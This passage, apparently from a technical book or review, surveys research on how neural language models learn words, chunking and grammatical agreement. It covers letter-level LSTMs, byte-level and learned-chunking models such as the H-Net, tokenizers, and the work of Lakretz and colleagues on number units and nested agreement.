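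Hermans and Schrauwen tested what each layer did by switching off one layer's contribution to the output at a time and having the network write text. Without the top layer's contribution, the network wrote strings about as long as words and made of common syllables, but few were real words. Without the bottom layer's, it soon began producing long runs of rare characters. They conclude that stacking alone gives the layers different time scales, so that higher layers cover longer stretches of text. They also warn that the layers' contributions depend on one another, which makes the effect of removing one hard to interpret.

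In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) looked at single memory cells in LSTMs trained on *War and Peace* and on Linux source code. One cell started high at the beginning of each line and declined with every character, so it tracked how long the line had become. Another switched on inside quotation marks. In the Linux code, some cells responded to comments or to the condition after an "if", and one became more active with deeper indentation.

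The cell that tracked quotations followed one for about 230 characters, although training could pass error signals back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues think such cells learn from short quotations first and then generalize to longer ones. To check that long memory mattered, they compared the networks with a model that predicts the next character from counts based on the preceding 20. The best recurrent network had a lower average loss on *War and Peace* (1.077 against 1.195) and on the code (0.84 against 0.889). Its advantage was largest for characters that depend on much earlier text. Its file was also smaller, at 11 megabytes against three gigabytes for the counting model.

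The cells they show are selected examples, and quotation marks and line breaks are visible characters, so a cell can respond to them without detecting unmarked structure such as words. Yova Kementchedjhieva and Adam Lopez came closer in 2018 when they found a single unit in an English letter-level network that seemed to track the ends of words and of morphemes, the meaningful parts of words such as "un-" and "-ing". But their text had spaces too, and a space is the most common character in English, so the unit may have been predicting spaces.

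### Wikipedia without spaces

Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, ruled out this explanation by deleting the spaces. They used the English, German and Italian Wikipedias, with about 2.3 billion, 819 million and 463 million words of training text. They lowercased the text and kept the punctuation. For each language they trained an LSTM and a simple recurrent network to predict the next character. For comparison, they trained an LSTM on whole words, with a vocabulary of the 50,000 most common.

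Each letter-level LSTM had a few units whose activity rose at the ends of words. For each language, Hahn and Baroni fitted a single threshold to the best such unit and counted activity above it as a word boundary. On new text, this method reached F1 scores of 87.7 for English, 86.6 for German and 85.6 for Italian. F1 combines the share of marked boundaries that are right with the share of true boundaries found, and a perfect score is 100. A probe using the whole hidden layer scored about 92 or 93.

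Those scores cover many common words that were also in the probe's training examples. A stricter test used no words from the training examples, and half its positions were ends of words. On this test, the single unit was right 77.5% of the time in English, 80.8% in German and 75.5% in Italian.

The unit's errors suggest that it tracks any sequence that recurs as a block. Many such blocks are words, but some are smaller and some are larger. In English it marked a boundary after "co" in "co-produced" and a weaker one after "pro". It split the German "Hauptaufgabe" (main task) into its actual parts, "haupt", "auf" and "gabe". It often failed to mark boundaries inside fixed expressions such as "Los Angeles" and the German "bis zu" (up to). It also wrongly cut "sie" (she) out of "sieben" (seven). Elman had expected errors of this kind.

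Hahn and Baroni tested the higher levels with tasks on word class, plurals, agreement and meaning. The table gives the percentage correct on some of these tasks. Except in the last row, the word-level LSTM's scores count only words in its vocabulary.

| Task | Chance | LSTM on letters | Simple network on letters | LSTM on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German noun or verb | 50 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 97.4 |
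| Italian noun or verb | 50 | 95.0 | 91.9 | 96.0 |
| German plurals formed by a vowel change | 50 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 97.5 |
| Italian article and noun, gender | 50 | 93.1 | 79.2 | 97.4 |
| Italian article and adjective, number | 50 | 99.0 | 84.5 | 100.0 |
| Missing word in an English sentence | 20 | 59.0 | 24.0 | 63.3 |

For the word-class task, a probe classified each word as a noun or a verb from the network's hidden state after the word's last letter. All the German words ended in "-en", such as "Westen" (west) and "stehen" (to stand), so the ending did not reveal the class. Hahn and Baroni trained the probe on only 20 words. Their baseline was an LSTM trained only to reproduce single words, so it had learned about spelling but not about how words are used in context. It scored 65.1% for German and 82.8% for Italian. The letter-level networks scored higher in both languages, so they must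 have learned something from context.

The word-level network did better on words it knew. But unlike a network that reads letters, it can encounter unknown words, and 92.3% of the German test words were not in its vocabulary. Its accuracy fell to 53.5% when it had to guess on those.

The letter-level LSTM came closest to failing on the plural test. German forms plurals in several ways. Hahn and Baroni trained the probe on nouns that add "-n", "-s" or "-e", then tested it on nouns that only change a vowel, such as "Apfel" and "Äpfel" (apple and apples). The letter-level LSTM scored 60.8%, better than chance but far below the word-level network. It did better on plurals in "-r", an ending that was also absent from the probe's training. The LSTM may therefore have represented "plural" partly as a kind of ending.

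To test agreement, researchers gave the network correct and incorrect versions of a phrase and checked which received the higher probability. In "der sehr rote Baum" (the very red tree), the article has to match the gender of "Baum", and eight letters separate the two. The "m" also doesn't reliably mark the end of the noun, because "Baumwolle" (cotton) begins the same way and takes a different article. With an adjective between article and noun, a baseline that counted word sequences did no better than chance, but the LSTM could still match the two. In a similar test on grammatical case, its accuracy stayed well above 80% with three words in between. On the case that follows "mit" (with), it slightly outperformed the word-level network. These phrases contained no misleading second noun, which would have made agreement much harder.

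The last task was to choose the missing word in sentences from Sherlock Holmes stories, given five options that all fit grammatically. An LSTM trained on Wikipedia letters got 34.1% right, but after training on 41 million words of nineteenth-century novels, again without spaces, it got 59.0%. The simple network remained near chance at 24.0%. It did worse than the LSTM on nearly everything, probably because it has a shorter memory, although Hahn and Baroni note that it may also have needed more training time.

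Hahn and Baroni also wondered whether their results depended on the huge amount of text. *BabyLM's First Words* (Goriely and Buttery, 2025) suggests that, for word boundaries, they don't. Goriely and Buttery trained small transformers on transcripts of speech addressed to children in 31 languages, written as phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, with the boundaries between words removed. About 180,000 words, roughly one thirteen-thousandth of the English text that Hahn and Baroni used, were enough for the networks to represent word boundaries, and more text brought little improvement.

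### Does the network use what a probe finds?

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. Goriely and Buttery ran the stricter boundary test on untrained networks, where the expected accuracy is 50%. Probes on these networks reached 51% for French but 68% for Italian. In their Italian data, four vowels end 84% of all words. Even an untrained network passes on some information about the sound it has just read, and a probe can use that to guess where words end.

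Hahn and Baroni counted 50% as chance in their version of the test. Their Italian network read letters, not phonemes, so the 68% figure doesn't apply exactly, but the true baseline is probably well above 50%. If so, the single unit's 75.5% for Italian is less impressive than it looks. The probe on the whole layer scored 82.9%, which is further above the baseline. In Goriely and Buttery's study, probes did significantly better on trained networks than on untrained ones in every language.

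Elman's method uses the network's own predictions, so it needs no probe. Goriely and Buttery turned it into a procedure that marks a word boundary wherever the network's uncertainty jumps. They also tried another cue, the probability the network assigns to the end of the utterance. The training data marked where utterances ended, and since every utterance ends at the end of a word, sounds that often end utterances also tend to end words. Morten Christiansen and colleagues had used this cue with a simple recurrent network in 1998, and it worked better than uncertainty in most of Goriely and Buttery's comparisons. Trained networks did significantly better than untrained ones in all 31 languages.

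With an untrained network as a baseline, the same procedure places boundaries more or less at random, yet it reached an F1 of 55 for Cantonese and 20 for Quechua. Cantonese words in the data average 2.4 phonemes and Quechua words 6.2, so a random guess is more likely to hit a boundary in Cantonese. We therefore can't conclude from these scores that one language is easier to segment than another.

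A harder objection is that a network may represent word boundaries without using them. Hahn and Baroni's tests of agreement and missing words used no probe, so the network must use some information about words to pass them, but that information need not come from the boundary unit. They did not try the most direct test, which would be to hold that unit's activity constant and see whether the predictions get worse, especially at the starts of words. Olah's team could trace image features through the weights from one layer to the next, but no comparable analysis connects the boundary unit to the features for nouns or plurals.

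### A network that has to decide where words end

Another way to deal with the objection is to build a network that can't ignore its own boundaries. Chung, Ahn and Bengio (2016), in *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave each layer of a stacked LSTM except the top one a boundary detector that outputs 0 or 1. At every letter, the detectors determine what a layer does:

1. If the layer's own detector gave 1 at the previous letter, the layer clears its memory and starts a new segment, using the state of the layer above as context.
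2. If not, and the layer below has just detected a boundary, the layer makes an ordinary LSTM update with the summary it receives from below.
3. Otherwise, the layer keeps its state unchanged.

The bottom layer updates at every character. Suppose its boundary detector outputs 1 at each space. The second layer does nothing while the letters of "cat" arrive. At the space, it receives a summary of "cat" and updates once, and the bottom layer starts afresh at the next letter. If the second layer's detector output 1 at the ends of phrases, the third layer would update once per phrase. The detectors learn where to put boundaries only from the error in predicting the next character.

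An output of 0 or 1 is a problem for gradient descent, because a step function is flat everywhere except at the jump, and its gradient is zero. Chung and colleagues use the step when the network makes its predictions. When they calculate the gradients, they replace it with a ramp:

max(0, min(1, (ax + 1)/2))

The gradients are then slightly wrong but still useful. On the smallest of their three text collections, they also raised a from 1 towards 5 during training, which made the ramp steeper and closer to the real step.

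In an example of 270 characters, the first layer updated 270 times, the second 56 times and the third nine times. The second layer updated about once every five characters, roughly the length of an English word with its space. The first layer's detector tended to output 1 at a space or just after it, but sometimes did so inside a word, as after "tele" in "telephone". The second layer's boundaries were harder to interpret. That layer split one passage into "consumers may", "want to move their telephones a" and "little closer to the tv set", which is close to a division into phrases, except that the "a" belongs with "little closer".

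The network also predicted text slightly better than an ordinary LSTM, scoring 1.24 bits per character on the Penn Treebank against the LSTM's 1.29. But the training text had spaces, so the first layer's boundaries do not show that the network could find words without them.

Kádár, Chrupała and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Hierarchical Multiscale LSTM*, tried to reproduce these results with code from the original team. Their closest versions scored 1.27 to 1.29 on the same text. Simplifying the last step, which turns the layers' states into a prediction, improved the score to 1.25. The same change brought an ordinary three-layer LSTM to 1.26, leaving the hierarchical model with almost no advantage.

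They could not reproduce the boundaries either. In one version, the first layer's detector output 1 at 42% of characters and the second layer's at 9%, the kind of separation the design should produce. Halving the slope of the ramp changed these figures to 31% and 21%, but the score stayed at 1.27. Kádár and colleagues found no relationship between how their networks divided the text and how well they predicted it. Training on prediction alone could produce quite different divisions, and the one that resembled words and phrases had no measurable advantage.

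## Do current language models still need a fixed vocabulary?

The networks in Hahn and Baroni's experiments read letters, but most current language models do not. Before training starts, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, usually of 30,000 to 300,000 entries. The model receives only each token's index number in that vocabulary. According to *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), every leading model still worked this way.

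The fluency of these models can't show that a network can find words in raw symbols, because the tokenizer has already found most of them. Models that read bytes are a better test. Computers store text in bytes, each of which has 256 possible values. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character takes three.

### What byte-pair encoding supplies

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, a method adapted from data compression. It builds its vocabulary by merging:

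1. Start with every single byte as a token.
2. Count all pairs of neighbouring tokens in a large text.
3. Turn the most frequent pair into a new token.
4. Repeat until the vocabulary has the chosen size.

Suppose a text contains "cat" five times, "cats" three times, "hat" four times and "hats" twice. The pair "a" and "t" occurs 14 times, so "at" becomes the first new token. The next merge joins "c" and "at", which occur together eight times, and the one after that joins "h" and "at", which occur together six times. If the merging stops there, the tokenizer cuts "cats" into "cat" and "s", and it cuts the new word "bats" into "b", "at" and "s".

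Byte-pair encoding builds its vocabulary only by counting how often adjacent symbols occur together, but the result helps a network a great deal. A common word becomes a single symbol that recurs thousands of times, so training can give it a good vector. However, tokenization also removes the spelling from the input, so "cat" and "hat" become two unrelated numbers.

This head start can be measured in bits per byte, the usual score for comparing byte models with token models. Lower is better, as with the bits per character that researchers used to score recurrent networks. An untrained model that guesses evenly among 256 bytes needs 8 bits per byte. One that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens averaging 4.6 bytes each needs log₂ 50,000 / 4.6, or about 3.4.

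Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although researchers often describe it as independent. On English web text, untrained models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Across 85 trained models with different tokenizers, they found that bits per byte hardly predicted task scores, with correlations on four benchmarks ranging from +0.02 to −0.30. Task scores are therefore the safer guide for comparing byte models with token models.

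### Cutting where the next byte is hard to predict

*ByT5* (2021) describes an early byte model, adapted from an existing multilingual token model with as few changes as possible. It read the 256 byte values directly and had a larger share of its layers in the part that processes the input. It handled noisy text better than token models did, but it needed far more computing power to run. This is because a text has about four times as many bytes as tokens, and a transformer does a full round of computation at every position.

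Much of that computation is unnecessary. After "Who composed the Magic Flute?" the first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but after "M" the rest of "Mozart" is easy. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, used this difference to decide where to run a large network:

1. A separate byte model with 100 million parameters reads the text and calculates, at each position, the entropy of its prediction, H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), over all possible next bytes v. Entropy is high when many bytes are plausible.
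2. A new chunk begins where the entropy exceeds a threshold or, in another version, where it rises sharply from one byte to the next.
3. A small transformer turns each chunk into one vector.
4. A large transformer runs once per chunk, and another small one converts its output back into bytes.

The prediction error of Elman's network also peaked at the starts of words, but these chunks are often not words. In a sentence about *Game of Thrones*, the "G" of "George R.R. Martin" was a chunk by itself. The "e" after it was also hard to predict, so it began a new chunk, which ran to the end of the name because the small model predicted the rest easily.

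Pagnoni's team trained an 8-billion-parameter byte model and a token model with the Llama 3 tokenizer on the same text, about a trillion tokens, using equal amounts of computation. The byte model averaged 61.1 on seven benchmarks and the token model 60.0. Part of this narrow lead came from lowering the entropy threshold from 0.6 to 0.1 after training, which divided the text into smaller chunks and improved the scores but required more computation per answer. A version that split the text at spaces averaged 58.0, but its longer chunks required less computation.

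The byte model also had something like a vocabulary. It looked up each string of three to eight bytes in a table and included the entry in the vector for the string's last byte. A hash function assigned the strings of each length to 500,000 numbered slots, so unrelated strings could share a slot. In a smaller model, removing the table raised the loss from 0.826 to 0.850 bits per byte.

### Learning the cuts during training

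In the Byte Latent Transformer, a separately trained model chooses the cuts. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, introduced the H-Net, which learns them together with everything else. Its lowest layers are state-space networks, a modern type of recurrent network that carries a state of fixed size from byte to byte. At each byte t, the H-Net computes

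p_t = ½ (1 − cos(q_t, k_{t−1}))

where q_t and k_{t−1} are learned projections of the representations of the current byte and the one before. If they point in the same direction, p_t is 0, and if they point in opposite directions it is 1. The network cuts wherever p_t is at least ½, and passes only the vectors at the cuts to the main network, a transformer.

A cut is an all-or-nothing choice, so it blocks the gradient, as it did in the multiscale network of Chung and colleagues. The H-Net gets around this by blending the main network's outputs. If z_j is the output for chunk j and P_j is the value of p at its cut, the layers above receive

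z̄_j = P_j z_j + (1 − P_j) z̄_{j−1}

A small change in P_j then changes the output slightly, and training can tell whether a more confident cut would have helped.

An additional loss term keeps the network cutting at roughly a target share of bytes, such as one in six. Without it, the network might cut at every byte or hardly at all. The designers therefore set the approximate number of cuts, and the network learns where to place them. The main network can itself be an H-Net, which cuts the sequence of chunks again.

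Hwang and colleagues trained their models on 100 billion tokens of English educational web pages. They matched the computation per byte to that of token-based transformers with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on seven benchmarks.

| How the model cuts the text | Matched to 760 million | Matched to 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's tokens | 53.3 | 55.5 |
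| No cuts (plain byte transformer) | 44.1 | not reported |
| Every six bytes | 51.6 | not reported |
| At spaces and similar characters | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| Learned cuts, one level | 53.6 | 56.2 |
| Learned cuts, two levels | 55.5 | 58.2 |

Reading bytes without any cuts lowered the score by nine points. At the larger size, one level of learned cuts did worse than cutting at spaces, and only the two-level model did clearly better. Learning the cuts also took data, since the larger token model was ahead in bits per byte early in training and the two-level H-Net overtook it only after about 30 billion bytes.

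Replacing the state-space layers with transformer layers made the predictions much worse, even when the H-Net read tokens instead of bytes. The advantage of state-space layers therefore doesn't depend on byte-level input. The team's explanation is that a fixed-size state forces a network to compress what it has read, as chunking requires.

### What the learned chunks look like

In English, the one-level H-Net learned to cut mostly at spaces. The first level of the two-level version cut at spaces and after the first few letters of words, and the second level produced words and word groups like "the backbone" and "such as". When the team deleted the spaces from a test passage, the network often still cut between words. But it had seen spaces throughout training, so this is weaker evidence than Hahn and Baroni's.

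Chinese is a better test because it has no spaces between words. On a Chinese benchmark that asks what ambiguous pronouns refer to, the two-level H-Net answered 66.3% of questions correctly. A model that cut at space-like characters scored 62.9%, and the token model 59.9%. The H-Net's final chunks averaged 5.8 bytes, or about two characters. Many Chinese words are that long, but chunks could have this average length without being words.

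On computer code, learned cuts had almost no advantage over cuts at spaces (0.3161 against 0.3163 bits per byte), and both did better than tokens (0.3376). Programmers already mark much of a program's structure with spaces and line breaks.

DNA has four letters but no agreed vocabulary of words. On the human genome, an H-Net needed about 3.6 times less data than a network that read single letters to make equally good predictions. The comparison favors the H-Nets, which had about twice as many parameters, and it included no token model. *DNACHUNKER* (2026) compares fixed-token models with a different network that also learns where to divide the sequence, and reports better results for that network on five benchmarks. Its segments were shorter in regions rich in functional elements and longer in repetitive stretches. Mutations also shifted its segment boundaries less than they shifted the boundaries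 set by byte-pair encoding.

### Replications and successors

The most useful independent check is *SOMBRERO* (Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues, 2026), from the German company Aleph Alpha. The team trained one-level H-Nets on 839 billion bytes of English, German, code and mathematics. On English and German benchmarks, an H-Net averaged 40.2%, against 36.8% for a token model with equal computation. With three times the computation, the H-Net scored 47.3% and the token model 44.3%. The team had fitted the token model's vocabulary to the same data mixture, so a poorly chosen tokenizer doesn't explain the gap.

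They also measured whether the H-Net cut in sensible places, by dividing the average difficulty of predicting the next byte at the cuts by the average over all bytes. The smaller H-Net scored 1.2, hardly better than cutting every fifth byte, which scores 1.0. Adding a loss term that rewarded cuts before hard bytes, along with some simplifications, raised the ratio to 3.0 and improved the predictions. At the larger size, the modified network had a ratio of 3.1 against 2.0 for the ordinary H-Net, but predicted no better. Kádár and colleagues had similarly found that a division that looked more sensible brought their recurrent networks no measurable gain.

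The H-Net's method also seems to depend on the layers around it. Dauncey and Wattenhofer (2026), in *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning*, put it into a simpler design made entirely of transformer layers, with 147 million parameters. It scored 1.386 bits per byte on new text, no better than the 1.376 of evenly spaced cuts. Their own method makes cuts at random, with learned probabilities, and then raises the probability of cuts that made the following bytes easier to predict. It reached 1.297, level with the 1.299 of a model that copied its cuts from byte-pair encoding. (All these models predict bytes, so none has a tokenizer's head start.)

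Their network learned to use words as its units only when the designers set a target chunk length of about one word. With a target of one cut every five bytes, it learned to cut at spaces without any rule about words. Smaller models with a target of one cut every two bytes cut almost exactly every two bytes.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained byte models of 200 million to 3 billion parameters without dividing the text into chunks, so every layer runs on every byte. These models outscored token models with the same number of parameters on standard text benchmarks. But with equal training computation, the token models always predicted text better, as measured in bits per byte. Running a token model's layers four times closed most of the gap at equal size and produced better question answering than the byte models achieved. Much of the byte models' advantage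 therefore seems to come from the extra computation that longer sequences require.

Their experiments on the internals of the 1-billion-parameter byte model bear more directly on whether networks find words. The team asked the model to copy strings of English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, and several consecutive output bytes attended to the same position. They then made seven of the 28 layers work on averages over chunks of about four bytes, without retraining. Benchmark scores stayed close to the original, whereas the same change badly damaged the token model.

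This intervention is stronger evidence than a probe because it changes the computation and measures the effect. It shows that the later layers can do without a separate representation of each byte, but not that the chunks are words. A separate small model set the chunk boundaries. The byte model also had some help with grouping, since it used a table of short strings like the one in the Byte Latent Transformer, and for the first 30% of training its input was averages of four neighbouring bytes.

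Other results from the past year show limits to the success of byte models. Minixhofer and colleagues converted Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter token model, into a byte model for less than 1% of a typical training budget. The byte model came close to the original on standard benchmarks, but the layers that do most of the computation had learned from tokens, so the conversion provides little evidence about learning from raw symbols. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) finds that masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden parts of a text in any order, depend on tokens in a way that next-symbol predictors do not.

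Learning where to split text can still help when there is little training text. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports that models that learned to split text while training on 100 million words scored higher on tests of linguistic knowledge than models with fixed tokens. Fixed tokens were good enough for language-understanding tasks when models were trained further on labelled examples.

It is less clear whether byte models need more text. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds that the best number of training bytes per parameter stays nearly constant across token lengths. But in Wang and colleagues' study, the best byte models used about three times as much text per parameter as the best token models. The byte models' training recipe, which packs four bytes into each early step, may account for some of the difference.

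### What token models know about spelling

A token model has to learn the level below its input, the characters in each token. The number for "cat" doesn't indicate that the word contains a "c", so the model has to infer this from the text, presumably from places where people spell words out or misspell them. According to earlier work that Minixhofer and colleagues summarise, models learn some of this but struggle with tasks that require using it.

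The CUTE benchmark tests this with tasks such as spelling a word or swapping two of its letters. Pagnoni's team gave it to their two 8-billion-parameter models, which were trained on the same text. The byte model scored 54.1% overall and 99.9% on spelling, while the token model scored 27.5% and 1.1%. Asked to swap "h" and "a" in "that", the token model answered "that" and the byte model "taht". The token model did better at deleting whole words, scoring 75.5% against 56.1%. Training on more text did not solve the problem, since Llama 3.1, with 16 times as much, scored 20.0% overall.

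Wang and colleagues (2026) found that token models' scores on CUTE rose from 69.9% at 200 million parameters to 80.8% at 3 billion, while every byte model scored above 99%. The two studies must have run the test differently, because even the smallest of these token models far outscored the much larger token model from 2024. In both studies, the byte models scored much higher than the token models.

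Token models are also fragile because they don't receive individual letters. Hwang and colleagues put random capitals into a test where the model picks one of four endings for a passage. The token model matched to 1.3 billion parameters scored 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the two-level H-Net scored 44.1%. A word in odd capitals breaks into unfamiliar tokens, but a byte model still receives mostly familiar letters.

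### Why tokens persist

Most of these comparisons match the number of arithmetic operations, not running time. Hwang and colleagues estimate that training with their code can take up to twice as long as training an ordinary model. Because the number of chunks varies from text to text, a batch can also overflow the computer's memory. Token-based models running on standard software have none of these problems. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) notes that the most popular training frameworks use byte-pair encoding by default and have highly optimised code for it. Later models have also followed the example of influential open models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA.

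Minixhofer and colleagues think the main obstacle is that developers keep improving token models' data, architecture and training after the initial run, so a byte model built from scratch would need a large investment to keep up. Learned cuts also haven't been tested at the size of the leading models. The H-Nets in the original study and the replication had at most 2.2 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter Byte Latent Transformer took its cuts from a separate model.

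The extra time it takes to generate text one byte at a time may be easier to reduce. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several symbols ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, where a 200-million-parameter model drafted for a one-billion-parameter model, byte models and token models both generated about 9.5 bytes of text per pass.

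## Do networks trained on text learn grammar, or patterns that resemble it?

A tokenizer finds most of the words in a text before training starts, but it doesn't find phrases. A network has to work out for itself that "the keys to the cabinet" is one unit, and that "keys" makes the unit plural. Hahn and Baroni's letter-level LSTM could match a German article to its noun across several words, but their test phrases had no second noun that could mislead it. Linguists use a harder test:

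The keys to the cabinet are on the table.

A speaker could choose the form of a verb by either of two rules. Under the tree rule, the speaker finds the subject phrase and matches the verb to its main noun. Under the nearest-noun rule, the speaker matches the verb to the most recent noun. Both rules give the right verb in "the keys are on the table", but after "the keys to the cabinet" the nearest-noun rule wrongly gives "is". Linguists call "cabinet" an attractor because it comes between the main noun and the verb and differs from the main noun in number (singular or plural).

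### Agreement in Wikipedia

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, collected about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia and cut each off just before a present-tense verb. They trained an LSTM with 50 units on 9% of them to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural, and tested it on most of the rest. It was wrong 0.83% of the time.

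That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a second network that received only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, was wrong in 4.2% of cases. A list of nouns is therefore enough for about 95% of the sentences, and a network could score very well without learning what a subject is.

The sentences with attractors are more informative. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the nearest-noun rule always failed, while the LSTM's error rate was 6.5% with singular subjects and 5.4% with plural ones. With four attractors, the LSTM's error rate rose to 17.6%, and that of networks given only the nouns rose as high as 84%. The LSTM must have used words other than nouns, and small grammatical words seem to have mattered most. Its error rate was 9.9% when a clause beginning with a word like "that" separated subject and verb, but 25% when the clause lacked such a word,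 as in "The landmarks this article lists here are".

But this LSTM had received the right answer, singular or plural, for every training sentence. Linzen and colleagues also trained a network of the same size only to predict the next word, then compared the probabilities it gave to the two forms of the verb. It chose the wrong form in 6.78% of sentences overall and did worse than chance on the hardest ones. Size didn't seem to be the problem, since a Google language model with 1.04 billion parameters chose the wrong form in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor, compared with 32.6% for the small model on the same sentences. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words does not give a network enough signal to learn this kind of grammar.

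### Grammatical nonsense

Two years later that conclusion no longer held. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, trained two-layer LSTMs with up to 650 units per layer to predict the next word in Wikipedia, and chose the training settings more carefully. On Linzen's sentences, their English network did far better than the earlier language models and came close to the network trained on the correct answers.

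A network can also get the verb right in "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" because it has learned that dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. To remove such clues, Gulordava's team took real sentences and replaced every noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a random word of the same class and form. This kept the grammar but removed the meaning, so "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". At least three words separated the two words that had to agree.

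The table shows the percentage of sentences in which the network gave the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one. The last column is for an LSTM that could use only a five-word window.

| Language | Real sentences | Nonsense sentences | Nonsense, five-word window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 | 78.0 |
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 | 58.2 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 | 85.7 |

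Native Italian speakers who took the same test scored 94.5% on the real sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense sentences, only slightly better than the LSTM. A model that counted five-word sequences scored between 43% and 62% on the nonsense sentences, so memorised phrases can't explain the LSTM's results.

The last column weakens the result somewhat. In Russian, a network with a very short memory scored within about three points of the full one, so most of that score doesn't require tracking anything over a long distance. Languages with many endings often mark number again on words between the two that must agree. In one Italian phrase from the test, "un film inutile ma almeno festivo e giovanile" (a useless but at least festive and youthful film), the adjective "festivo" is singular and much closer to the last adjective than "inutile" is. English has few such endings, and there the full network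 scored 16 points higher than the short-memory one, but the English test had only 41 real sentences, of two types.

### Two units and a switch

Accuracy alone can't show which rule a network follows, because many rules give the same answers on most sentences. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) therefore switched off the 1,300 units in Gulordava's English network one at a time, repeating the agreement test each time.

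Only two units mattered consistently when an attractor stood between the subject and the verb. Removing the first lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0% on sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor. Removing the second lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2% on sentences with a singular subject and a plural attractor. The first unit carried plural number from the subject to the verb, and the second carried singular number.

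An LSTM's memory cell can do this because of how it updates:

C_t = f_t · C_{t−1} + i_t · C̃_t

C is the content of the memory, C̃ is the new value on offer, and f and i are gates between 0 and 1 that the network computes at every word. The two number units use the gates in this way:

1. At the subject, f is low and i is high for the number the unit handles, so the old content goes and the subject's number comes in.
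2. Over the following words, f is close to 1 and i is close to 0. The content stays the same, whatever nouns go by.
3. Just before the verb, a third gate opens and the unit's output raises the probability of verbs with the right number.

The gates need a signal that marks where the subject's phrase ends. Lakretz's team looked for units whose activity tracks how deeply a word sits in the sentence's tree. They found one that became active at the subject, stayed active until the verb, even when a clause with its own verb came in between, and then dropped sharply. Its connections to the two number units are among the strongest those units receive, positive to the f gates and negative to the i gates, so the number units keep their stored values while it is active.

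Of the work on text, the study by Lakretz and colleagues comes closest to the chain that Olah's team traced from edges to curves. The researchers traced the weights between units and, where possible, checked the units' roles by removing them. They also found ten other units that track only whether the most recent noun is singular or plural, so the same network contains something like both the tree rule and the nearest-noun rule. When the network chose the wrong verb, the two long-distance units were nearly always right, and the researchers suspect that the nearest-noun units had outweighed them.

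### Where nesting breaks

If so few units carry grammatical number over a distance, a sentence that requires tracking the number of two nouns at once should be difficult. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old," the network has to store that "keys" is plural until it reaches "are", while also storing that "man" is singular until it reaches "holds".

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested this prediction in Italian. They first checked that the mechanism was not particular to one network by training 19 more that differed only in their random starting points. In all 20, removing fewer than four units reduced accuracy on agreement with plural subjects to chance. Then they gave Gulordava's Italian network nested sentences. It did well on the outer verb, but worse than chance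 on the inner verb when the two subjects differed in number and a phrase like "near the cabinets" came in between.

A score below chance means the network was systematically wrong, probably because it gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject, which was still in its memory. A crude rule, "use the number of the first noun", would produce the same error and would also get "the keys to the cabinet are" right. But that rule doesn't explain why the network did better than chance on the inner verb when that verb came right after its subject, as in "the keys that the man holds are", where the short-distance units could help.

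Lakretz's team tested 61 Italian students on the same sentences, asking them to spot wrong verbs. The students also made more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one, but they performed above chance.

Transformers at first had the same weakness. Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, found that four transformer models were nearly perfect on the inner verb when it directly followed its subject, but fell below chance when three words were added between them.

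Later work showed that the failure of 2021 was not a limit of transformers as such. *Language Models as Models of Language*, a 2024 review, reports that transformers handle nested agreement as well as people do once the prompt contains a few examples. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes tests in which a large model beat people on almost all the nested structures, and eight examples in the prompt improved both models in that comparison. Giving the models examples seems fair, because the Italian students had 40 practice sentences in each session and learned after every answer whether it was right. *Language Models as Models of Language* adds that people, too, may need some practice before they do well on the hardest cases.

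### How deep can a network nest?

Some limits do follow from mathematics. Nested subject-verb agreement works like nested brackets. Each subject opens a bracket and its verb closes it, with one kind of bracket for singular and another for plural, and the inner pair must close before the outer one. To continue a string of brackets correctly, a network has to remember which ones are still open and the order in which they opened.

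Suppose there are k kinds of bracket and up to m can be open at once. With m open there are k^m possible lists to remember. A recurrent network with d units, each storing p bits, can be in at most 2^(pd) different states, and it needs a separate state for each list. So

2^(pd) ≥ k^m, and therefore d ≥ m · log₂k / p

No network of fixed size and precision can handle unlimited nesting, but people don't nest clauses without limit either. English speakers rarely nest them more than three deep, and they find deeper nesting hard to follow.

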